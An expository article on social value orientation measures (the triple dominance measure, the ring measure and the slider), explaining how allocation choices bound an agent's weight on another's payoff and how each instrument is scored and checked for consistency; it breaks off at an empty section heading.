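# Social value orientation measures as estimates of an agent's weight on others' payoffs

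## What a weight on another's payoff is, and how allocation choices reveal it

Social value orientation (SVO) is how much weight a decision-maker gives to another's payoff relative to their own. The concept comes from social psychology, and economists study much the same thing under names such as "social preferences" and "distributional preferences". Researchers in both fields needed the concept because people often depart from the common simplifying assumption that they maximise their own gains and are indifferent to everyone else's. Murphy and Ackermann (2013), in *Social Value Orientation*, a review of the theory and its instruments, call that assumption precise and powerful but frequently wrong.

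Researchers measure SVO by having someone choose between divisions of money or points. In one such choice, a person can take 100 points and leave a stranger 50, or take 85 and leave the stranger 85, and the stranger has no say. The equal split gives the chooser 15 fewer points and the stranger 35 more, so anyone who cares only about their own total takes the 100. Someone who takes the equal split has treated 35 points for the stranger as worth at least 15 of their own, or at least 15/35 of a point (about 0.43) for each point the stranger gains.

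### The weight as a number

The calculation rests on a simple model of what the chooser wants:

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff

Here U is utility, the quantity the chooser tries to make as large as possible, and w is the altruism weight. It is zero for someone indifferent to the other person and negative for someone who dislikes the other's gain. Preferring 85 each to 100 and 50 means that

85 + 85w > 100 + 50w, so 35w > 15, so w > 15/35 ≈ 0.43.

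Someone who takes the 100 has a weight below 15/35, or about 0.43, and someone with a weight of exactly 15/35 has no preference either way. The weight is the most points the chooser would give up to add one point to the other's total, so both payoffs have to be measured in the same unit.

An agent whose utility has exactly this form is a linear agent. Real people may not be linear. Someone who gives the stranger's points no weight but dislikes unequal outcomes could also take the 85 each. Inferring a bound on w from one choice is therefore valid only if the linear model describes the person making it.

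Some authors put a weight on each payoff. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which concerns artificial agents that learn from rewards, multiplies the agent's own reward by α and the other's by β, and notes that this linear form covers most of the orientations in the literature. When α is positive, only the ratio of the weights affects choices, so we can divide by α to get the formula above, with w = β/α.

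### The payoff plane and the angle

The self-other payoff plane is a graph with the chooser's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. Every division of points is one spot on this plane. The option that favours the chooser is at (100, 50), and the equal split is at (85, 85).

A linear agent is indifferent between allocations that lie on the same line, where its own payoff plus w times the other's is constant. When w is 0, these lines are vertical because the agent cares only about its own payoff, which is on the horizontal axis. When w is 1, they slope downwards at 45 degrees because transferring payoff from one person to the other doesn't change the sum.

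The agent's utility rises fastest in the direction perpendicular to the lines of equal utility. A step of length one at an angle φ above the horizontal raises the agent's own payoff by cos φ and the other's by sin φ, so utility rises by cos φ + w sin φ. This sum is largest where its derivative, −sin φ + w cos φ, is zero. That happens when tan φ = w, so utility rises fastest at the angle arctan(w), which is about 23 degrees for a weight of 0.43 and 45 degrees for a weight of 1. The SVO angle is the direction in which a person's actual choices point in this plane, and the method relies on the hope that it matches arctan(w).

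Engineers often start from the angle. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives a car a utility of cos(angle) times its own objective plus sin(angle) times a pedestrian's. Dividing by the cosine gives own + w × other, with w = tan(angle). The version with sines and cosines still works at 90 degrees, where the weight on one's own payoff is zero and w has no finite value. Past 90 degrees in either direction, the agent would be trying to make itself worse off. The formula with w cannot express those angles, and *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024), a mathematical treatment of two-player games, sets them aside as abnormal.

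Psychologists usually name four directions in the plane after types of people, but MacCoun and Polcz (2017), in *Social Propensities*, prefer an older vocabulary of strategies that they trace to David Messick and Charles McClintock. They prefer it because a word like "prosocial" can mean many things, whereas MaxJoint specifically means giving the two payoffs equal weight. The last column of the table shows which allocation each type would pick from (50, 100), (85, 85), (100, 50) and (85, 15), with the chooser's payoff first.

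| Idealised type | Strategy | What the type maximises | Angle | w | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | MaxOther | the other's payoff | 90° | no finite value | (50, 100) |
| Prosocial | MaxJoint | the sum of both payoffs | 45° | 1 | (85, 85) |
| Individualist | MaxOwn | own payoff | 0° | 0 | (100, 50) |
| Competitor | MaxRel | own payoff minus the other's | −45° | −1 | (85, 15) |

The competitor gives up 15 points, compared with (100, 50), to lower the other person's payoff by 35, because that widens the competitor's lead from 50 to 70. The prosocial type in the table is a joint-gain maximiser, someone who wants the largest total regardless of who receives it.

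The four allocations come from *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011). Up to rounding, they lie on a circle of radius 50 centred at (50, 50), and each type picks the one that lies in its own direction from the centre. On a full circle, a linear agent with any weight w would likewise pick the point at angle arctan(w).

Griesinger and Livingston supplied this geometry in 1973. They described a person's choices with a single parameter, motivational orientation, which represents the relative weights on the two players' outcomes. The motives that earlier researchers had defined separately were particular values of this parameter. People could now also fall between the named types, so it became natural to report an orientation as a number.

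A choice between two allocations shows which side of a dividing direction an agent is on. That direction is at right angles to the line through the two allocations. For (100, 50) against (85, 85) it is 23 degrees, or w = 0.43, so individualists and competitors prefer (100, 50), while prosocials and altruists prefer (85, 85). Further choices narrow the range. Suppose a person who chose (85, 85) also prefers it to (50, 100). Moving to (50, 100) would give up 35 points to give the other person 15 more, so w is below 35/15, or 2.33. If the same person also prefers (100, 50) to (50, 100), w is below 1. For a linear agent, the three choices together imply that w is between 0.43 and 1, or between 23 and 45 degrees.

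### Why the other person gets no move

Long before these tasks existed, psychologists studied cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player's move also depends on what they expect the other to do, so cooperating does not by itself show concern for the other.

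Greiff, Ackermann and Murphy (2018), in *Playing a Game or Making a Decision?*, show that a small change can turn an allocation task into a prisoner's dilemma. Two people choose between (100, 50) and (85, 85) at the same time, and each receives what they keep plus what the other leaves them. If both choose the equal split, each gets 170. If both take the 100, each gets 150. If only one takes the 100, that person gets 185 and the other gets 135.

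A strictly linear agent would choose the same way in the game as alone. The equal split still gives the agent 15 less and the other 35 more, whatever the other does, so the dividing weight stays at 0.43. But someone who dislikes gaps between the two totals would take the 85 each when choosing alone and might defect in the game. If they expect the other to take the 100, the equal split would leave them with 135 and the other with 185, while taking the 100 would leave both with 150. They would then take the 100, even though their preferences haven't changed.

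In many prisoner's dilemmas, even a linear agent's choice depends on what it expects the other player to do. With the textbook payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3, so it is worthwhile only if w is above 0.67. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, so it is worthwhile only if w is above 0.25. An agent with a weight of 0.5 therefore defects when it expects cooperation and cooperates when it expects defection, so an observer cannot infer the weight from the move alone.

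Experimenters knew early on that the same move can have different motives. In the 1960s Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, had players write down on each round what they expected the other to choose. They counted defection as exploitation if the player expected cooperation, and as defence if the player expected defection.

Later studies that measure preferences and expectations separately find that both matter. Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, used public goods games, in which people decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits the whole group. Both people's SVO and their beliefs about others' contributions predicted how much they paid in. Using both measures, Ackermann and Murphy (2019) accounted for more than half of the variation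 in individual contributions.

When one person makes the whole decision, they don't have to predict what the other will do, so their choice depends only on how they rank the outcomes. Dean Pruitt took a step toward this in 1965 when he proposed what Keiffer and Deutsch call the decomposed prisoner's dilemma. It shows each player what their own action gives to each side, instead of the usual table of joint results, but it is still a game because both players act. Messick and McClintock, in *Motivational Bases of Choice in Experimental Games* (1968), used choices between payoff pairs to find out what the chooser wants. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) also credits them with defining SVO as a weight on others' payoffs relative to one's own.

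Because of this history, the term "decomposed game" is used in two senses. In the strict sense it means a choice between payoff pairs for self and other in which the other person has no move. Greiff and colleagues use it for the version in which both people choose and both choices count, and they point out that this format makes the strategic side harder to see without removing it. How an SVO study paid its participants therefore matters when judging its results. The experimenter can appoint half the participants as deciders and the rest as receivers, or let everyone choose and then toss a coin to settle whose choice takes effect. The coin toss method collects data from everyone but seems to make people a little more generous. In Greiff and colleagues' experiment, the average angle was 19.5 degrees with the coin toss and 16.5 degrees among people who knew they were the deciders.

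### The instruments and the assumption behind them

Researchers mostly use three instruments. The triple dominance measure has nine decomposed games with three options each and classifies people as prosocial, individualistic or competitive. The ring measure has 24 two-option games whose options lie on a circle in the payoff plane, and the sum of the chosen payoffs gives an angle. The slider measure has six primary items and nine optional ones. In each primary item, the respondent chooses a point on the line between two payoff pairs, such as (100, 50) and (85, 85), and the average payoffs across the six items give a single angle. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses the slider measure with language models.

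Anyone who uses a score from one of these tasks to describe an agent elsewhere assumes that the score holds across situations. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) describe the idea that the slider captures a stable trait as its central premise. MacCoun and Polcz are more interested in temporary states, and expect choices outside the laboratory to reflect the person, the relationship and the situation.

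Greiff and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to worry. Their 192 participants completed shortened versions of the same six slider items four times, once as appointed deciders or receivers, once with the coin toss, and twice with both people's choices counting. Of these last two versions, one showed the payoffs as pairs and the other as a full table. Only 16 people had the same angle every time. Between the two versions that differed only in layout, the average angle barely changed (17.3 against 18.8 degrees), but the typical person's angle shifted by about 12 degrees, some up and some down, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.41.

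The paper compares that figure with a correlation of 0.915, which Murphy and colleagues had found when people repeated the ordinary slider a week later. This comparison favors the paper's conclusion a bit, because the 0.915 came from other people using the full-length items, and no one in the 2018 experiment took the same version twice. Some of the disagreement may therefore be noise, though it would take a lot of noise to explain all of it. The preferences themselves may also change. Ackermann and Murphy found that people's concern for others shifted somewhat over a repeated game, in response to what the other players did.

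## Measuring with fixed options: decomposed games and the ring measure

The triple dominance measure and the ring measure are older than the slider. In both, people choose from a short list of fixed payoff pairs, so someone who would prefer an amount between two options has to pick one of them. Each answer therefore gives only a bound on the weight, like the bound of 0.43 from the choice between (100, 50) and (85, 85), and the designer's choice of amounts determines where the bounds lie.

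### Nine choices with three options

Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997), in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*, printed the whole triple dominance measure in an appendix. The instructions ask respondents to imagine that chance has paired them with a stranger, "the Other", whom they will not knowingly meet. Points have value for whoever gets them, and no answer is right or wrong. Respondents then circle a letter in each of nine items. This is the first:

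| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You get | 480 | 540 | 480 |
| Other gets | 80 | 280 | 480 |

Option A gives the chooser the largest lead over the other person, 400 points. Option B gives the chooser the most points, and option C has the largest total, 960 points. The measure is named for this design, in which each option is the best by one of three standards. Option C also has the smallest gap between the two payoffs, so both people who want equality and people who want the largest total pick it.

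To score the measure, the researcher counts how many of a respondent's answers are prosocial, individualistic and competitive. The researcher assigns a type to anyone with at least six answers of that type and leaves everyone else unclassified. Van Lange and colleagues gave the items to 573 people on a university campus in Amsterdam and classified 248 as prosocial, 164 as individualistic and 46 as competitive. The other 115 (20%) were unclassified.

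The instructions tell respondents that the Other is making choices too, and that those choices will also give points to both of them. Van Lange and colleagues included this to create some interdependence between the two. As in Greiff and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, this makes no difference to a linear agent but can change the answers of someone who dislikes gaps between the final totals. A researcher who wants a decomposed game in the strict sense can tell respondents that the Other has no choice to make, though the wording then differs from earlier studies.

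### Where the borders lie

In the first item, choosing C over B means the chooser loses 60 points and the other gains 200. A linear agent prefers C to B only if w is above 60/200, or 0.3. Choosing A over B also means losing 60 points, but the other loses 200, so the agent prefers A to B only if w is below −0.3. An agent with w between −0.3 and 0.3 chooses B.

The same calculation for all nine items gives slightly different borders. The payoffs below list the chooser's points first.

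| Item | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive | Prosocial if w is above | Competitive if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480, 480 | 540, 280 | 480, 80 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 500, 500 | 560, 300 | 500, 100 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 520, 520 | 580, 320 | 520, 120 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 490, 490 | 560, 300 | 500, 100 | 0.37 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 500, 500 | 560, 300 | 490, 90 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
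| 6 | 500, 500 | 570, 300 | 500, 100 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 7 | 510, 510 | 560, 300 | 510, 110 | 0.24 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 500, 500 | 550, 300 | 500, 100 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 490, 490 | 540, 300 | 480, 100 | 0.26 | −0.30 |

An agent with a weight just above 0.30 gives seven prosocial answers, to every item except 4 and 6. An agent just below 0.30 gives prosocial answers only to items 7, 8 and 9, and its six individualistic answers are just enough to classify it as an individualist. An agent just below −0.30 gives seven competitive answers, and one just above −0.30 gives seven individualistic answers. The borders for the whole measure are therefore exactly 0.3 and −0.3, or about 17 degrees either side of zero. The nine items together estimate w no more precisely than the first item alone, and the repetition only protects against careless answers.

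A linear agent that makes no mistakes therefore always gets a type, unless its weight is exactly 0.3 or −0.3. The 115 people without a type in Amsterdam must have answered somewhat inconsistently or wanted something that the linear model leaves out. Unfamiliarity with the task may partly explain this, because in Murphy and colleagues' study the share without a type fell from 18% in the first session to 3% a week later.

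For a linear agent, the number of prosocial answers rises from 0 to 9 as w goes from 0.24 to 0.37 and is constant outside that range, so using it as a finer score adds little information about w. An error-free linear agent can give 4, 5 or 6 prosocial answers only if w is exactly 0.3. Differences in the count between people therefore mostly reflect how consistently they answered, or motives other than a weight on others' payoffs.

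The six-of-nine rule screens out people who aren't paying attention fairly well. Someone who always circles the same letter gives three answers of each kind and so gets no type. Someone who answers at random reaches six of a kind about 13% of the time, with all three types equally likely.

This protection disappears if the researcher pools individualistic and competitive answers. *Personality Variables*, a guide to instruments for people who study social dilemmas, mentions classifying respondents as "proself" if they make six choices that are either individualistic or competitive. Two of the three options in every item are then proself, so someone who answers at random is classified as proself 65% of the time and prosocial 4% of the time. Researchers who want only two groups should apply the rule to the three types first, then merge the individualists and competitors.

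### Twenty-four pairs on a circle

Liebrand (1984), in *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour*, used the ring measure to study how people's motives affect their behaviour in a game with many players. The options are 24 points spaced 15 degrees apart on a circle centred at zero in the self-other payoff plane. If the radius is $15, the point at angle θ pays the chooser $15 cos θ and the other person $15 sin θ. Each of the 24 items offers two neighbouring points, so every point appears in two items.

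Much of the circle lies below zero, so the options often involve losses for the chooser, the other person or both. UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, a catalogue entry from the business school of the University of British Columbia, includes a sample item. Option A gives the chooser $14.50 and costs the other $3.90, and option B gives the chooser $13.00 and costs the other $7.00. These are the points at −15 and −30 degrees, except that the loss in option B should be $7.50, so the $7.00 is probably a misprint. With the correct amount, a linear agent prefers B if w is below about −0.41, but with the misprint, w must be below about −0.48. Computing the amounts is therefore safer than copying them.

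The researcher adds up the payoffs the respondent chose for themselves across the 24 items, and separately those they chose for the other. These two totals are the coordinates of a vector whose direction is the SVO angle. Software should compute the angle with the two-argument arctangent (atan2), because the ordinary arctangent of one total divided by the other gives the same answer for opposite directions.

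If the study needs types, the usual borders are halfway between the ideal directions:

- competitive from −67.5 to −22.5 degrees
- individualistic from −22.5 to 22.5 degrees
- cooperative, the ring's name for prosocial, from 22.5 to 67.5 degrees
- altruistic from 67.5 to 112.5 degrees

Four more types fill the rest of the circle, including martyrs, who want to help the other person and hurt themselves, and sadomasochists, who want both people to lose.

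The ring measure's border between individualists and prosocials, at 22.5 degrees, corresponds to a weight of 0.41, whereas the triple dominance border is at 0.30. The ring measure therefore classifies an agent with a weight of 0.35 as an individualist, and the triple dominance measure classifies it as a prosocial, even if it makes no mistakes on either.

The length of the vector measures consistency, and researchers express it as a percentage of the longest possible vector, which is twice the radius. *Personality Variables* notes that researchers often drop participants whose vector is shorter than 60% of that maximum.

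### Why the total points the right way

Adding up 24 choices may look like an odd way to find a direction, but it can be proved to work for a linear agent. Let φ be the agent's own direction, arctan(w). Its utility at the point with angle θ is the radius times

cos θ + w sin θ = √(1 + w²) × cos(θ − φ).

The square root is the same for every point, so only a point's distance from φ around the circle matters. In each item, the agent chooses whichever of the two neighbouring points is closer to φ.

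The agent chooses B, the point closest to φ, in both of the items that include it. The point directly opposite B is the furthest from φ, so the agent never chooses it. Each of the other 22 points has one neighbour that is closer to φ and one that is further away, so the agent chooses it once.

If the agent had chosen each of the 24 points once, the total would be zero, because every point cancels the one opposite. The agent actually chose B twice and never chose the point opposite B. Leaving out the opposite point has the same effect on the total as adding another B, so the total is 2B, a vector that points toward B and is twice as long as the radius.

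The ring score of an error-free linear agent is therefore arctan(w), rounded to the nearest 15 degrees. (An agent exactly halfway between two points is indifferent in two of the items and can score either point or the angle between them.) Each score covers a range of weights:

| Score | Point, with radius 15 | Range of w |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (15.0, 0.0) | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| 15° | (14.5, 3.9) | 0.13 to 0.41 |
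| 30° | (13.0, 7.5) | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| 45° | (10.6, 10.6) | 0.77 to 1.30 |
| 60° | (7.5, 13.0) | 1.30 to 2.41 |
| 75° | (3.9, 14.5) | 2.41 to 7.60 |

The negative scores mirror these, so −30 degrees means a weight between −0.77 and −0.41.

An agent with a weight of 0.5 has a direction of 26.6 degrees, and the nearest point is at 30 degrees. That point is worth the most to the agent, at 13.0 + 0.5 × 7.5, or about 16.7, compared with 16.4 for the point at 15 degrees and 15.9 for the point at 45 degrees. Over the 24 items, the agent collects 26.0 for itself and 15.0 for the other, which is a vector of length 30 at 30 degrees. Taking the tangent of that angle as the weight gives 0.58 instead of 0.5, an error that comes entirely from rounding the agent's direction to the nearest point.

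### What careless answers do to the vector

Each mistake replaces a chosen point with its neighbour and moves the total by 3.9, the distance between neighbouring points on a circle of radius 15. Suppose the agent with a weight of 0.5 makes three mistakes, one after another:

| Mistake | Total for self, other | Angle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0, 15.0 | 30° | 100% |
| Takes (−7.5, 13.0) over (−3.9, 14.5) | 22.4, 13.5 | 31° | 87% |
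| Also takes (7.5, −13.0) over (10.6, −10.6) | 19.3, 11.1 | 30° | 74% |
| Also takes (10.6, 10.6) over (13.0, 7.5) | 16.9, 14.2 | 40° | 74% |

In each of the first two mistakes, the agent takes an option that is worse for both people, which lowers its utility by more than 4 points. These mistakes shorten the vector a lot and hardly turn it. The third mistake lowers utility by only 0.8 points, because the agent likes the two options almost equally, but it turns the vector by 10 degrees and barely changes its length.

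Vector length is a weak check because it mostly reflects large mistakes, while small mistakes near the respondent's own direction distort the angle more. If the third mistake were the only one, the score would be 37.5 degrees and the vector would still have 99% of its full length. For a linear agent with a clear preference in every item, a score between multiples of 15 degrees is therefore a sign of at least one mistake rather than a finer measurement.

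The 60% rule allows for occasional mistakes but excludes nearly everyone who answers at random. Each mistake shortens the vector by at most about 13% of its full length, so anyone who makes three or fewer passes. If someone tosses a coin for each item, the vector is usually around 30% of its full length and exceeds 60% only about 3% of the time.

A short vector can come from consistent choices as well as careless ones. Someone who cares only about making the two payoffs equal takes the point at 45 degrees twice, because the payoffs there are the same, but also takes the point at −135 degrees twice, where both people lose $10.60. They never take the points at −45 and 135 degrees, where the gap is largest. The extra choices at opposite points cancel, and so do the missing ones, so the vector has length zero. Few people would take equality that far, but the example shows that the length measures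 consistency with the linear model. A researcher who drops everyone with a short vector may be dropping some people with stable preferences.

Losses can have a similar effect. Items on opposite sides of the circle involve the same trade-off. Going from (14.5, −3.9) to (13.0, −7.5) costs the chooser 1.5 and the other 3.6, and so does going from (−13.0, 7.5) to (−14.5, 3.9). For a linear agent, the ring is therefore 12 questions, each asked twice. A person who feels losses more keenly than gains might answer the two versions differently, because the chooser gains money in one and loses money in the other, and might end up with a shorter vector as a result.

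### Rings without losses

Researchers can remove the negative amounts by adding 15 to every payoff, which moves the centre of the circle and makes the amounts run from 0 to 30. A linear agent still makes the same choices because both options in each item rise equally. Researchers must then subtract 24 × 15, or 360, from both totals before computing the angle. Without this step, nearly everyone looks cooperative, with a perfect individualist scoring 43 degrees and a perfect competitor 42.

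It is less clear whether people also choose as before. In an early report on 113 subjects, Chan, Chowhan and colleagues (1998) found that angles moved towards cooperation when the ring had only positive amounts, although the distribution of types did not change significantly. *Value Orientations, Income and Displacement Effects, and Voluntary Contributions* (Buckley, Chowhan and colleagues, 2001), by largely the same team, reports no significant effect of moving the centre or changing the radius. Subjects also played a voluntary contributions game. Scores from rings centred at zero explained a significant part of what they contributed, but scores from displaced rings did not.

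That last result is only a weak reason to prefer the ring with losses, because a significant result for one version and a non-significant result for the other don't establish that the two versions differ. But it does bear on the best-known criticism of the ring, which is that only 55% of subjects in Murphy and colleagues' study answered it consistently. They had put all their instruments on a scale from 0 to 100, so their ring had no losses either.

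Real losses are awkward to collect from participants. A consistent competitor's choices on a ring of radius 15 take about $21 from the other person, so the experimenter would have to give everyone money at the start to cover such losses. Hypothetical amounts avoid this, and Mentzakis and Mestelman, in *Hypothetical bias in value orientations ring games*, found no evidence that using them changes people's orientations or consistency.

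### Choosing between the two

The triple dominance measure is the better choice when time is short and the study only needs to sort people into groups. It has nine items, all the amounts are positive, and anyone can score it by hand. Its results are also easy to compare with past work because, according to *Personality Variables*, it is the most commonly used SVO measure. It is a poor choice for estimating the weight an agent puts on others' payoffs, because agents with weights of 0.31 and 1 both count as prosocial, and so does an altruist who gives their own payoff no weight.

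The ring measure is better when the size of the weight on the other's payoff matters, when that weight might be well above 1 or strongly negative, or when the respondent might put a negative weight on their own payoff. The triple dominance measure classifies respondents of this last kind as ordinary types. It counts a martyr, who picks the equal split in all nine items, as a prosocial, and a sadomasochist, who picks the smallest total each time, as a competitor. On the ring they score 135 and −135 degrees.

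When a person scores that far round the circle, researchers should first suspect a misunderstanding. For example, an individualist who mixes up the two payoffs gets a perfectly consistent score of 90 degrees. An artificial agent could really have such a preference, since a sign error in its reward could produce it.

Both instruments are coarse, so researchers who need to tell a weight of 0.45 from one of 0.75 will want the slider. Fixed options have an advantage when some respondents may be answering at random. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* found that the slider had the highest test-retest reliability of the three instruments but classified random answers as some types more often than others. On the two older measures, random answers are equally likely to point to any type, and the usual exclusion rules remove most of them.

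## Giving and scoring the slider measure

In each item of the slider measure, the respondent picks a point on a line between two payoff pairs, so they can choose intermediate amounts. Murphy and colleagues based the six primary items on the allocations that four idealised types pick, written here with the respondent's payoff first: (50, 100) for the altruist, (85, 85) for the prosocial, (100, 50) for the individualist and (85, 15) for the competitor. Each item is the straight line joining two of these points, and the six items cover every possible pair.

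| Item | Left end | Right end | Allocations joined | Cost to the chooser per point the other gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | prosocial, competitive | 0 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | competitive, individualistic | −0.43 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | altruistic, prosocial | 2.33 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | altruistic, competitive | 0.41 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | individualistic, altruistic | 1.00 |
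| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | individualistic, prosocial | 0.43 |

In item 1 the chooser gets 85 at every point, so giving the other person more doesn't reduce the chooser's own payoff. In item 2 both people get more towards the right end, and a linear agent would choose the left end only if it were willing to give up some of its own payoff to lower the other's. In the remaining items, the chooser has to accept a lower payoff to raise the other's.

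### Paper, buttons or a slider

The paper version has nine payoff pairs along each line. In item 5, they run from (100, 50) to (50, 100), with (75, 75) in the middle, and each step moves about 6 points from the chooser to the other person.

The respondent marks a point on the line and then writes the two amounts beside it, for example 81 and 69. The written amounts repeat the mark, so if they don't match it, the researcher knows that the respondent misunderstood the task. The nine pairs are evenly spaced and rounded to whole points. Respondents may also mark a point between two pairs, though Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) report in *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation Slider* that they rarely do.

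In the online version, respondents drag a handle and watch the two amounts change. Crosetto and colleagues wrote versions for z-Tree and oTree, two programs that economists use to run experiments. Researchers using z-Tree can choose between nine buttons and a continuous slider, while the oTree version has only the slider. The *SVO Slider App*, a free web application, also records how long each answer took, computes the angle and flags inconsistent answers.

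The original online version shows the items in random order, and the newer programs can too. The order doesn't affect the calculation of the angle, but the consistency check requires knowing which answer belongs to which item. The numbering can also cause confusion, because Murphy and colleagues swapped items 1 and 5 between their March 2011 draft and the published paper.

### Paying for the choices

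Murphy and colleagues used a lottery to give people a reason to answer truthfully. In each session, they drew four people and carried out one choice from each, paying both the chooser and another randomly selected participant. Each point was worth 50 Swiss cents, so a choice could pay the chooser up to 50 francs.

The oTree version can pay respondents for one randomly drawn item or for the sum of all six. Paying for one item is safer. If all six count, a respondent who wants equal totals can take more in one item and give it back in another, so the answers no longer show what they would choose in each item alone.

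Crosetto and colleagues offer two ways to decide who gives to whom. In one, each person gives to the next around a circle, so everyone gives to one person and receives from another. In the other, the program pairs people up and randomly picks one of each pair as the giver. They added the pairs because someone in a circle might give more in the hope that a third person will make up for it. Picking the giver at random works like the coin toss in Greiff and colleagues' experiment, where the toss seemed to make people slightly more generous.

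Many researchers don't pay participants for their choices. In Greiff and colleagues' experiment, 96 people answered the same items as the deciders hypothetically and averaged 19.5 degrees, while the 96 paid deciders averaged 16.5. Scores varied so much within both groups that this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Scoring one set of answers

Suppose a respondent to the nine-option version gives these answers:

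| Item | For self | For other | Closer to | Rather than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 85 | prosocial | competitive |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | individualistic | competitive |
| 3 | 85 | 85 | prosocial | altruistic |
| 4 | 63 | 68 | altruistic | competitive |
| 5 | 81 | 69 | individualistic | altruistic |
| 6 | 89 | 76 | prosocial | individualistic |
| **Mean** | **83.83** | **72.17** | | |

The four idealised allocations lie on a circle centred at (50, 50), so the angle has to start from that centre. Subtracting 50 from each mean leaves 33.83 for self and 22.17 for the other. The SVO angle is then

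arctan(22.17 / 33.83) = arctan(0.655) = 33.2°.

The ordinary arctangent is enough here, unlike on the ring, because no set of answers can bring the mean for self below 67.5. Most software returns the angle in radians (0.58 in this case), and multiplying by 180/π converts it to degrees.

### The transitivity check

The last two columns of the table are for checking consistency. An answer closer to one end suggests the respondent prefers the allocation at that end, and an answer exactly in the middle suggests indifference. The six items cover every pair of allocations, so the answers should produce a ranking with no cycles.

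The easiest way to check for transitivity is to count how many comparisons each allocation wins. In the example, the prosocial allocation wins three, the individualistic two, the altruistic one and the competitive none. If there are no ties, counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0 always mean that the answers are transitive, and the wins give the ranking. Any other counts mean there is a cycle. For instance, if the respondent had chosen (87, 19) in item 2, they would prefer individualistic to altruistic, altruistic to competitive, and competitive to individualistic.

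In Murphy and colleagues' study, 98% of respondents gave transitive answers. The ranking in the example was the most common, at 27%. Another 25% also put the prosocial allocation first and the competitive one last, but preferred the altruistic allocation to the individualistic one.

A transitive ranking doesn't guarantee that the linear model fits. In the same study, 13% of respondents ranked the allocations prosocial, individualistic, competitive, altruistic. A linear agent prefers the prosocial allocation to the individualistic one only if w is above 0.43, and the competitive allocation to the altruistic one only if w is below 0.41, so no linear agent has this ranking. Someone who particularly dislikes having less than the other person could rank them this way.

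The check also misses a lot of careless answering. Someone who chooses an end of each item by coin toss produces one of 64 equally likely patterns. Of these, 24 are transitive, so random answers pass 37.5% of the time. Always choosing the left end, or always the right, produces a cycle, so the check catches both.

Researchers can also check the length of the vector, as on the ring. The length is the distance from (50, 50) to the point given by the two means. In the example, it is √(33.83² + 22.17²), or about 40.4. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues excluded responses with a length below 35. In their Dutch panel, 9% of responses were intransitive and 7% were too short. Together the two rules removed about 14%, so few responses failed both checks. Raising the length cut-off to 40 would have excluded 36% of responses.

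The length check is especially useful with on-screen sliders. The oTree version can start each handle in the middle of its line, and someone who clicks through without moving any of them gets mean payoffs of 80 for self and 62.5 for other. Their angle is 22.6 degrees, just high enough to count as prosocial. They pass the transitivity check if midpoints count as indifference, but their vector is only 32.5 long. Starting the handles at random positions avoids giving all such people the same score, and requiring respondents to move each handle is better still.

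### The angles of the perfect types

Even with perfect answers, an altruist scores below 90 degrees on the slider and a competitor scores above −45 degrees. The table shows what each idealised type chooses.

| Item | Altruist | Joint-gain maximiser | Individualist | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, any | 85, 15 |
| 2 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 85, 15 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
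| 4 | 50, 100 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 85, 15 |
| 5 | 50, 100 | any | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 6 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| Mean for self − 50 | 20.0 | 34.2 to 25.8 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Mean for other − 50 | 36.7 | 25.8 to 34.2 | −5.8 to 5.8 | −11.7 |
| **Angle** | **61.39°** | **37.09° to 52.91°** | **−7.82° to 7.82°** | **−16.26°** |

Two of the types have a range of scores because each is indifferent between the options in one item. Every option in item 5 totals 150, so a joint-gain maximiser could choose any of them. An individualist gets 85 from every option in item 1, and scores exactly 0 only by giving the other person 50. In practice, people who otherwise choose selfishly tend to give the other person the full 85 in this item. The most common individualistic score in Murphy and colleagues' data was 7.82, the top of the range.

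Counting wins gives a person with that score the ranking individualistic, prosocial, competitive, altruistic. The published list of rankings doesn't include this one, but it shows 25% of respondents with individualistic and prosocial tied, followed by competitive and altruistic. These are most likely the same people. The script that Murphy and colleagues provide for computing the rankings may treat such answers differently from a count by hand.

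Someone who dislikes inequality also gets a prosocial score. Murphy and colleagues give an angle of 37.48 degrees for a person who always picks the smallest gap between the two payoffs, but this figure holds only for the nine-option version, where the most equal pair in item 4 is (63, 68). On a continuous slider, the person can choose (64.6, 64.6), which lowers the angle to 36.6 degrees. Both angles are so close to the joint-gain maximiser's range that researchers need the nine secondary items to tell the two motives apart.

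### Where the borders come from

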